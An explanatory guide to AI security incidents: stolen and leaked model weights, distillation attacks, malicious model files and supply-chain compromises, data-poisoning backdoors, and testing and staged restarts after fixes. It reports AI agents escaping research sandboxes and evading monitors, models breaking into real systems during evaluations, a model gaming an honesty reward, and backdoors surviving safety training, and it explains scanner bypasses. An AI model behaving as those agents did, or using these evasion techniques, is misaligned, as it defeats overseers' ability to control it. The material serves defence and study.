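No network limit would have prevented the two best-known leaks of weights, because the developers had handed over the files themselves.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. Meta had no intruder to shut out, so it sent removal requests to websites that hosted copies or download tools. But the torrent didn't depend on any one website, because each person who downloaded the files also passed pieces of them on to others. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. That July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

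In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that it answered much like a model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He said the copy was watermarked, meaning that Mistral had marked it to recognise it later. Mistral had given this model to only a few customers, which presumably made the source easier to find than in Meta's case. Mensch didn't insist on removal and suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral. The company had newer models by then, so it could be relaxed about the leak.

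Mistral traced the copy to its source but couldn't recover it. Model weights are an ordinary file and run without contacting their developer, so the developer can't switch off a copy. A court can order a known holder to delete the file but can't enforce an order against an anonymous one. The copy loses value only as better models appear, and even then it keeps any dangerous abilities it has.

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. This is fairly weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a spy has good reason to keep quiet and a company may have no clear legal duty to announce it.

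Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider and took what Greig calls "datasets and other AI-related data". This may or may not include model weights, so a customer that keeps a fine-tuned model there should ask. The software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. That prevents another theft but doesn't affect anything the intruders had already copied.

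The size of a stolen archive can help show whether it contains a model's weights. In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell internal files from Mistral, for $25,000 according to ForkLog. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes an archive of about 5 gigabytes and 450 code repositories, which nobody had publicly confirmed as authentic. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so the archive can't have contained a large model. It could have contained training code or passwords that give access to a large model. Mistral confirmed that attackers had compromised a code management system, but said that its hosted services, user data and research environments were untouched, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

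### What a holder can do

Most of a provider's safeguards are outside the weights, so a thief doesn't get them.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs on the provider's servers | Absent |
| Monitoring, speed limits and account bans | The provider's account system | Absent |
| Refusals learned in training | The weights | Present, but fairly cheap to train away |
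| Later corrections | The provider's current version | Absent from the stolen version |

Hardware is a modest obstacle to running a stolen model. Holding 1 TB of weights in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 GB each, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $48 an hour. That would deter a curious teenager, but a company or a criminal group could easily afford it.

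The provider should base its assessment on tests it ran with the safeguards off. Results from the public product would understate the danger, because its filters block many harmful requests. If the unprotected model can help someone write working attack software, the provider has to assume that whoever holds the copy can use that ability.

Two further risks are easier to overlook. If the weights contain memorised personal data, the theft may also leak that data gradually through the model's outputs. The holder can also test millions of manipulative prompts on the stolen copy, where the provider has no account to ban, and send only the successful ones to the hosted model. After a theft, the provider should monitor its filters more closely and replace the hosted model sooner than planned.

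Nobody can reverse the theft of a model, so most of the useful work comes before it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank possible projects. Protecting weights while they are in use, by decrypting them only inside secure hardware, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module for storing them ranked eighth. Incident response playbooks were not in the top ten for importance but ranked third for value for money. Several of the people behind the ranking work for companies that sell AI security services. They disclose this conflict, and RAND, the research institute involved, asked independent reviewers to consider it.

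### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When an outsider does it without permission, security teams call it model extraction or a distillation attack. The outsider gets a model that imitates some of the original's abilities, but doesn't get the original's weights.

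Investigators have to look at accounts in groups because no single request looks wrong. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that the attacker uses the system as its designers intended, but on a much larger scale and with more carefully designed questions.

In the most detailed public report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

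| Company | Exchanges | What the requests were after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't state the period, but over three months that would be seven or eight a day, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. A usage limit on each account would have missed nearly all of these accounts.

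These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has not published the records behind them. It attributes each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because the accused companies are its competitors and it uses the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. The figures may well be accurate, but they measure only how much the accounts collected, not how much the rival models improved as a result.

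Whether this counts as theft is also disputed. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Using false accounts breaks Anthropic's terms, so a response team can act on that without deciding whether distillation is theft.

### Recognising the accounts and keeping the records

Most of the signs in the table come from Anthropic's report. Each also has an innocent explanation, so investigators should look for several of them in the same group of accounts.

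| Sign | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Many accounts share a payment method | A company pays for its staff |
| Accounts send requests at coordinated times | Scheduled jobs start on the hour |
| Tens of thousands of prompts vary one pattern | A product puts each user's question into the same template |
| Prompts ask for the reasoning behind a finished answer | A teacher is preparing worked solutions |
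| Much of the traffic moves to a new model within a day | Developers are keen to try it |

Some accounts may belong to victims. If criminals are reselling a company's stolen key, banning the account punishes the company, so the provider should first call the company and replace the key.

Before closing any accounts, the team saves their prompts, outputs, payment details, creation dates and network addresses. It suspends automatic deletion for these accounts, as far as its agreements and privacy law allow. The outputs show which abilities an imitator could have copied, and the records may be needed in court. Legal 500 notes that weights may qualify as trade secrets, but the owner would have to prove that the imitation is substantially derived from the original, which may require new technical methods. Similar answers are weak evidence by themselves, since many models learn from the same public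 text.

### Blocking or watching

Blocking stops the known accounts at once but reveals to the operator which ones the provider has found. Anthropic describes reseller networks that replace each banned account with a new one, and reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic learned this because the accounts were still open, but the open accounts also let MiniMax keep collecting answers.

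In an invented example, an operator has 5,000 accounts that each send 20 requests a day and can open 500 more accounts daily. The provider has found 2,000 of the 5,000.

| Response | Requests prevented before the operator recovers |
| --- | --- |
| Block the 2,000 now | 100,000 over 4 days |
| Watch for five days, find all 5,000, then block them | 550,000 over 10 days |
| Watch for five days, find only 3,000, then block them | 210,000 over 6 days |
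| Find and block all 5,000, and tighten sign-up so that the operator can open only 50 a day | 5,050,000 over 100 days |

If the provider watches for those five days, it answers 500,000 requests in that time. Watching is worthwhile only while the team is still finding many more accounts each day. The last row is the most useful because it shows that slowing the creation of new accounts achieves nine times as much as even a perfect round of bans. Anthropic accordingly tightened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most.

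The provider should block immediately if the requests concern something dangerous, such as weapons or attack software, because the answers can do harm regardless of who trains on them. Otherwise, the incident lead should set an end date and a maximum number of requests before monitoring starts. Anthropic is developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for honest customers. This will be difficult to do secretly, because a wrongly suspected customer would get a worse product without knowing why.

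### Malicious code and trained behaviour

An altered model can contain ordinary malicious code, which runs when somebody opens the file. It can also contain a backdoor trained into the weights.

| | Malicious code in the file | Behaviour trained into the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it acts | When a program loads the file | When the trigger appears in the context |
| What it can do | Steal passwords, install other programs | Change what the model writes or which tools it calls |
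| How to look for it | Malware scan, or opening the file in isolation | Tests of behaviour and specialised scanners |
| What stops it | A file format that can't contain code | Going back to weights from before the training |
| What remains afterwards | Stolen passwords and an infected computer | Anything the model wrote or did under the trigger |

Some model files can carry malicious code because they are partly programs. Python developers have often saved models in a format called pickle, which can include instructions that the computer runs while loading the file. Hugging Face's safetensors format holds only numbers and a short description of them. Converting a suspect file to safetensors removes the code but keeps any backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's numbers.

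In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle files on Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. The attacker had put malicious code at the start of each file and broken the file further on. A computer that loaded the file ran the code, which gave the attacker remote control, and then reported an error. An engineer who sees a model fail to load and moves on to another may therefore already have an infected computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file, partly because it couldn't process the broken format. Hugging Face removed both files within a day of the report.

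Later in 2025 another security firm, JFrog, published three more ways to get past the same scanner, Picklescan, one of which required only a misleading file extension. These scanners check files against a list of known dangerous instructions, and no such list is complete. A clean scan is therefore enough to justify opening the file on an isolated machine with no passwords on it, but not putting the model into service.

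Attackers spread malware through add-ons as well as model files. In February 2026 the malware-checking service VirusTotal found malicious packages posing as skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The packages contained ordinary software backdoors and password-stealing programs.

### When somebody may have altered the model

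1. *Compare hashes and signatures for every file.* A digital signature combines a hash with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file. The team should take the expected values from its own separate record.
2. *Quarantine the file and everything derived from it.* This includes fine-tuned and compressed versions, models trained on its outputs, and copies on developers' laptops. Each of these has its own correct hash, so a search for the bad one won't find them. The team needs a record of which model each version came from.
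3. *Check the loader, templates and adapters.* The loader is the program that reads the weights. Some models come with their own, which can run any code. A chat template arranges the conversation into the form the model expects, and can contain simple program logic. In 2025 the security firm Pillar Security demonstrated that an altered template can slip extra instructions into the context. The weights are then unchanged, and their hash matches.
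4. *Search for a backdoor.* The team tests the suspect model and a trusted earlier one on the same inputs and looks for differences. If it finds nothing, that does not clear the model.
5. *Rebuild from a known-good version.* CoSAI's advice for containment is to switch to a safe stored version, and for recovery to recreate or retrain the model from a trusted starting point. The team should do this on a clean machine with new credentials.

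In an invented example, the furniture shop downloads a free model in May and fine-tunes it on customer conversations in June. In July it makes a compressed version for its phone app and uses the June model to write 3,000 practice conversations for training a replacement. In September the shop learns that the downloaded file came from an impostor's page. It has to quarantine the original, the June and July models and the 3,000 conversations. If the file also contained malicious code, the shop must replace every password on the computers that loaded it. It can still use its customer conversations to fine-tune a different model.

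Guidance from the NSA and allied agencies, summarised by TechInformed, recommends quarantining and testing outside data before it enters internal systems. Under that guidance, the shop would have kept the May download on an isolated machine until somebody had checked who published it.

### TeamPCP and the software around the models

The 2026 attacks that investigators attribute to TeamPCP, which Google's incident response firm Mandiant tracks as UNC6780, mostly targeted the software that people use with models. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant found that the group stole AI service credentials and "proprietary AI data", which may or may not have included model weights.

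LiteLLM is an open-source program that connects applications to many companies' models. Because it often has the keys for all of them, it is a good place to steal credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that on 24 March somebody bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The company thinks the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building releases. LiteLLM names no group, but *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP.

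The code collected passwords, cloud keys and database credentials and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. One of the two versions included a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nobody used LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was the first company to confirm a breach linked to these versions.

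LiteLLM replaced the maintainers' credentials, stopped all releases and hired Mandiant. Staff audited earlier releases back to version 1.78.0 by computing each one's hash, searching it for known traces of the attack and comparing its contents with the source code. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the software during a window of more than five hours to check their version, although the bad versions were mostly unavailable after the first 40 minutes. It told everyone who had run either bad version to replace every credential on the machine, because deleting the software would not stop the attacker from using credentials already copied. Users of the official container image were safe because its build instructions named exact versions instead of taking the latest.

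In May the group's self-spreading program, Mini Shai-Hulud, reached Mistral. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, attributes the malicious version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package to TeamPCP. The program stole credentials and used them to infect any other package it could publish. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026), the project's source repository had no trace of version 2.4.6. Anyone who compared the package with the source would have noticed this immediately. The package was software for calling Mistral's models, and there is no indication that anyone altered the models.

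### What a valid hash or signature proves

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. Like a matching hash, it does not rule out that the file was already malicious.

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images and separated the stages of its release process. But LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 its own release process "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0 with malicious code inside. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. LiteLLM replaced the signing key two days later and stopped using a stored key in November. It hasn't attributed the October attack to TeamPCP.

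| Malicious release | How it was published | Signature check | Comparison with the source project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March | Uploaded directly to PyPI | LiteLLM had not yet begun signing images | Reveals the change |
| Mistral's package 2.4.6, May | Outside the project's release process | No release record to check against | Reveals that no such version exists |
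| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | By the project's own release process | Passes | Needs an independent rebuild from clean source |

Retraining a model can't confirm that the published version hasn't been tampered with, because random choices and tiny rounding differences usually give two training runs on the same data slightly different weights. Programs are easier to check this way, since compiling the same source code under controlled conditions can produce identical files.

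### How few documents it takes

An attacker who can influence a model's training data can tamper with the model without access to its weights or the release process. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included poisoned documents. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

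With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. With 100, the attack didn't work reliably. Roughly the same number worked for every model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This contradicts a common assumption among researchers that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

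Producing gibberish is a mild and easily recognised behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would teach a model something subtle, such as writing insecure code for one customer. It also doesn't show whether the pattern continues in much larger models, or how well such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

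Responders still shouldn't dismiss a compromised data supplier just because it provided a tiny share of the documents. In a collection of 10 million, 500 documents make up only 0.005%, but that is twice the number that sufficed in the experiment.

### Searching for a backdoor

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, which would take 29 days to test at 1,000 a second. Testing every three-word phrase would take about 4,000 years. The trigger may also be a date, a programming style or a customer's name.

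In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that avoids this search. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gets the model to produce fragments of memorised text, then tests which fragments change its behaviour and internal activity as a trigger would. It needs the model's weights, but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

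The researchers tested the scanner on models in which they had planted backdoors. When the trigger produced a fixed sentence, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These are good results for a difficult problem, but the samples are small. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If an organisation scans 1,000 downloaded models, two of which have backdoors, even a 2% rate would produce about 20 false alarms and perhaps two correct detections.

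Missing a backdoor would be more serious. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it may miss a backdoor that makes the model write varied insecure code. The researchers tested it on backdoors they had made themselves, in models of up to about 14 billion weights, which are much smaller than the largest in use. An attacker who has read the paper can try to train a model that doesn't reveal its poisoned examples. The scanner also can't help a deployer that rents a hosted model.

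So a positive result is a good reason to quarantine a model, while a negative one only lowers the suspicion. Suppose that, before the scan, investigators put the chance of a backdoor at 20%. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%:

(0.20 × 0.12) ÷ (0.20 × 0.12 + 0.80) = 0.029

That risk may be acceptable for a model that suggests sofa colours, but probably not for one that can transfer money. For subtler backdoors that the scanner catches only half the time, the chance is still 11%.

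### Choosing what to rebuild from

Further training is a poor substitute for replacing a suspect model. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models and then applied the usual safety training. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

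The team has to go back to a version from before the alteration, and which version is safe depends on how the attacker got in. If somebody swapped the file on a server on 3 September, the copy from August will do. If the attacker poisoned a dataset that the organisation first used in April, every model trained on it is suspect, including the August copy, even though its hash matches the recorded one. The team then needs the last model from before April, or a new one trained without the suspect data.

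If nobody knows when the model was altered, the organisation can either return to the oldest version that still does the job or switch to a model from a different source. An old version may have known security flaws and give weaker answers, while a new model will need new prompts and more testing. The furniture shop never had a trustworthy copy of the model it downloaded in May, so its only option is to switch to a model from a different source.

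## Recovering: testing the repair and returning to service

Once the furniture shop has a replacement model, it has to decide when customers can use it. Testing the model once on the input that triggered the fault isn't enough, because the model may pass by luck.

### What "fixed" can mean

Some repairs make a fault impossible, such as code that limits the email tool to the customer's own address. A few tests of that code are enough.

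A new system prompt, a filter or a retrained model usually only makes the fault rarer. For these repairs, "fixed" should mean that the failure rate is below a stated limit for a stated kind of input. The limit depends on the harm. The shop could probably tolerate an odd answer in one conversation out of 100, but not a leak of another customer's address in one out of 10,000, which would be one leak every two days. When the tolerable rate is too low to confirm by testing, the shop needs a repair in program code.

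### The rule of three

After a repair, the team can use the replay formula in reverse to find the highest failure rate *p* that is compatible with *n* clean runs. The usual cut-off, called the 95% upper bound, is the rate at which all *n* runs would be clean only 5% of the time. The rule of three puts this bound at about 3/*n*. It follows from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

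| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 1,000,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 10 |

The true failure rate may be much lower, even zero, but 3,000 clean runs can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. A single failure in those 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

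Teams can easily overstate what they have tested. If engineers run 300 conversations ten times each, they have 3,000 runs, but some conversations may trigger the fault nearly every time and the others never. In that case they have effectively tested only 300 cases, and the bound on the failure rate is 1%. Trying many repairs and keeping whichever one passes also weakens the result. If 20 draft prompts each fail 0.1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get through 3,000 runs without a failure. The team should retest the chosen repair on new inputs.

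The bound also holds only for inputs like those tested. Thousands of clean runs on English website chats don't give a bound for Spanish messages sent through the phone app.

For an attacker, the bound is almost meaningless, because he doesn't choose his inputs at random. If one wording in a million defeats the repair, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Developers can search for such wordings by red-teaming, which means having people or programs play the attacker. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success and refusal were the only defence, an attacker would probably succeed within eight attempts. (OpenAI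 also runs separate filters and bans accounts.)

### What to test

The test set should start with the recorded incident and extend to inputs the repair might have missed or damaged. For Anna's case it might look like this:

| Test | Example | What a failure would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original input | Anna's conversation, with the planted email | The repair doesn't work |
| Paraphrases | 50 rewordings, including a polite request and a fake delivery notice | The repair blocks a wording, not the attack |
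| Other languages | The same instructions in Spanish and Polish | The filter works mainly in English |
| Other channels | The phone app, a PDF, a memory note | One route bypasses the repair |
| Earlier incidents | The discount conversations, questions about the canary customer | The repair has brought back an old fault |
| Ordinary tasks | 500 real conversations about deliveries and returns | The repair has broken something useful |

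Engineers need to run these tests in a sealed copy of the application, with the planted email back in the context. Testing only with the cleaned archive would show that the archive is clean, but not whether the assistant would resist the next planted email. They should also run every attack on the old version, because a test that the old version passes can't show that the repair helped. They should keep some paraphrases of the attacks secret from whoever is making the repair, who might otherwise tune it to those exact sentences.

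Repeating old tests after a change is called regression testing. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks it found in earlier testing, and also runs new attacks. It built another test from the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and giving the model a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in that situation, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would attempt such an attack.

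Anthropic also added tests after its models broke into real organisations' systems during evaluations. It acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. One new test is a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, which checks whether the model stops or looks outside it.

### When a stricter filter costs too much

The test set includes ordinary tasks because a team can pass nearly any attack test by making the system refuse more requests. In a hypothetical example, a retailer's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, 50 of them attacks. The team can set its new filter at three levels.

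| Setting | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 10 (20%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Medium | 4 (8%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Strict | 1 (2%) | 5,000 (5%) |

Going from loose to medium stops six more attacks and refuses 900 more customers, or 150 customers per attack stopped. Going from medium to strict stops three more attacks and refuses another 4,000 customers, or about 1,330 per attack stopped. If each refusal costs $5 in staff time, each additional attack stopped costs $750 when going from loose to medium and about $6,700 when going from medium to strict. If a successful attack causes an average loss of $2,000, only the change to medium is worth its cost.

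The retailer could still use the strict setting for messages that lead to a refund, where an attack costs it more money and there are far fewer messages to refuse. It should expect the filter's advantage to shrink as attackers adapt, while the refusals continue. It is also worth measuring refusals separately for each language, because an acceptable average can hide a group of customers whom the filter refuses constantly.

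OpenAI openly accepted this drawback when it prepared Astra for release. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants and to interrupt some legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. A business that runs agents overnight through the API therefore needs to know which jobs stopped halfway.

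### Returning in stages

Even a good test set leaves out some things customers do. A staged return lets the team find some of these while the assistant has few users or little access. The plan below is for the furniture shop's assistant and uses invented numbers.

| Stage | What runs | Closer monitoring | Stop if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Staff only, with simulated tools, for 600 conversations | Somebody reads every conversation | The fault returns once |
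| Small share of traffic | 5% of customers, no tools, for three days | An engineer reads all alerts and 50 other conversations a day | The fault returns once, or the assistant refuses eight ordinary requests in a day |
| Read-only tools | All customers, with order lookup, for five days | A program compares each lookup with the logged-in customer | One lookup reaches another customer's order |
| Full tools | Address changes and email as well, under close watch for 30 days | The on-call engineer gets an alert for every blocked action | One email or address change goes through without the customer's request |

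A stopping rule needs to allow for chance. The second stage has 250 conversations a day, and if the assistant normally refuses 1% of ordinary requests, the shop should expect two or three refusals a day. Five or more would happen by chance about one day in nine, so a limit of five would keep halting a healthy system. Eight or more would happen about once in 240 days.

A stage with no visible faults can also reassure people more than it should. If the fault occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the second stage's 750 conversations have only a 53% chance of showing it. They can't reveal a misused tool either, because the assistant has no tools yet. The shop should move to the next stage only when it has seen enough conversations, even if that takes longer than planned, and any engineer on duty should be able to go back a stage without asking permission.

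One named person accepts the remaining risk in writing. This person should be answerable for the harm, such as the head of customer service, rather than the engineer who made the repair and wants it finished. The note can be short: the tests allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%, the email tool can reach only the customer's own address, and the acceptance expires after 90 days. If nobody will sign, the shop keeps the assistant at the previous stage.

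### The restart conditions of October 2026

The federal practices for SI training and evaluation include a set of restart conditions for agents. According to the National Law Review, developers should do the following before agents resume work:

- rebuild from verified copies of the weights, the surrounding software, the container images and the tool settings;
- patch or report every vulnerability the agent exploited;
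- check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work;
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- document the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

The Vanguard USA adds that training, evaluation or deployment should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The agencies set no failure rate or number of tests, so two companies can apply very different standards.

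The replay in this list tests the controls rather than the model. Engineers can feed the agent's recorded actions to the new monitor and see at which step it would have intervened. This works even if the retrained model no longer misbehaves. The furniture shop could do it with the tool calls from Anna's conversation.

The agencies warn that recovery during training can also make bad behaviour harder to detect, because a developer who penalises the model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid the monitor. A developer can reduce this danger by returning to a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from February, when the company was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards high-scoring attempts at tasks. The model had begun writing notes to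 an imaginary reviewer and piling up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had encouraged the behaviour, and resumed from the earlier version.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted in 2026

After the July incidents, both companies stopped some of their work and published reasons for resuming it.

| Company and work stopped | What resumed, and when | Stated condition |
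| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale work, after two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The run, on 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Internal and external evaluations, by 31 August | A monitor that blocks escapes and stronger isolation; outside testers commit to a list of practices |
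| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Most RL, by 31 August, after several weeks | A monitor adapted for training; some environments still awaited manual review or a newer monitor |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Both, on 1 October, after 11 days | Attack tests, repairs and restricted internet access |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August 2026, OpenAI says it first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. It then cleared the workloads one by one, moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. The return was therefore staged by type of research rather than by share of traffic. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

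Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are unusually specific, which makes them much easier to check than a condition such as "stronger evidence of alignment". A tester has to verify the network settings before every evaluation and let the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision. The tester also has to confirm that the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it.

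OpenAI's August conditions did not prevent another incident. About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. News reports at the time linked the new pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI would not resume until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses. This condition is weak because only OpenAI could judge whether it had met it.

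The evidence OpenAI later published is better than the condition. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it restarted training. It concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from the monitors. Difficult routes could still remain, as could easy ones that a monitor would have to catch in time.

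One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A team that relies on an outside repair should therefore check that the version it runs contains the repair.

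The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. As of 22 October neither organisation had verified this, so the claim still rested on the word of OpenAI, which had an interest in the repair being sound.

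By December 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January, while smaller research continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident caused the delay, so it was a precaution rather than a recovery. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

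### The post-incident review

CoSAI recommends a blameless review, in which people reconstruct what happened and ask why the mistake was easy to make, without looking for someone to punish. Staff who fear punishment will leave out details the review needs. CoSAI also recommends giving each resulting action an owner and a deadline, and tracking it until it is finished.

The review should change tests, permissions and playbook steps, and each change needs a measure. For Anna's case, the shop's list might include these:

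| Change | Owner and deadline | How to tell whether it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test: run the planted emails and their paraphrases before every release | Lead engineer, two weeks | The release software refuses a version without a result |
| Permission: limit the email tool to the customer's own address | Application engineer, three days | A monthly attempt to write to another address always fails |
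| Playbook: search for the attacker's address before reopening the archive | Incident lead, one week | In a drill, staff find all nine emails within 30 minutes |
| Log: record the version of each retrieved document | Data engineer, one month | Staff can trace 20 randomly chosen answers to their exact sources |

OpenAI's new rule for alerts is an example of a changed playbook step. In June, on-call staff traced a warning to the company's test agents and let the run continue. Under the August procedure, a likely breach of a critical boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring behind the rule uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

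A review also has to examine how people handle warnings. In April, before the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and required every repaired one to pass a new certification. But it later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. A team can measure how often it wrongly dismisses warnings by having a second person recheck a random sample of the dismissed ones every month.

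CoSAI suggests using material from an incident in later training. That can help, but the model may only learn to recognise the attack, as in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The team should keep part of the material out of training and use it for tests.

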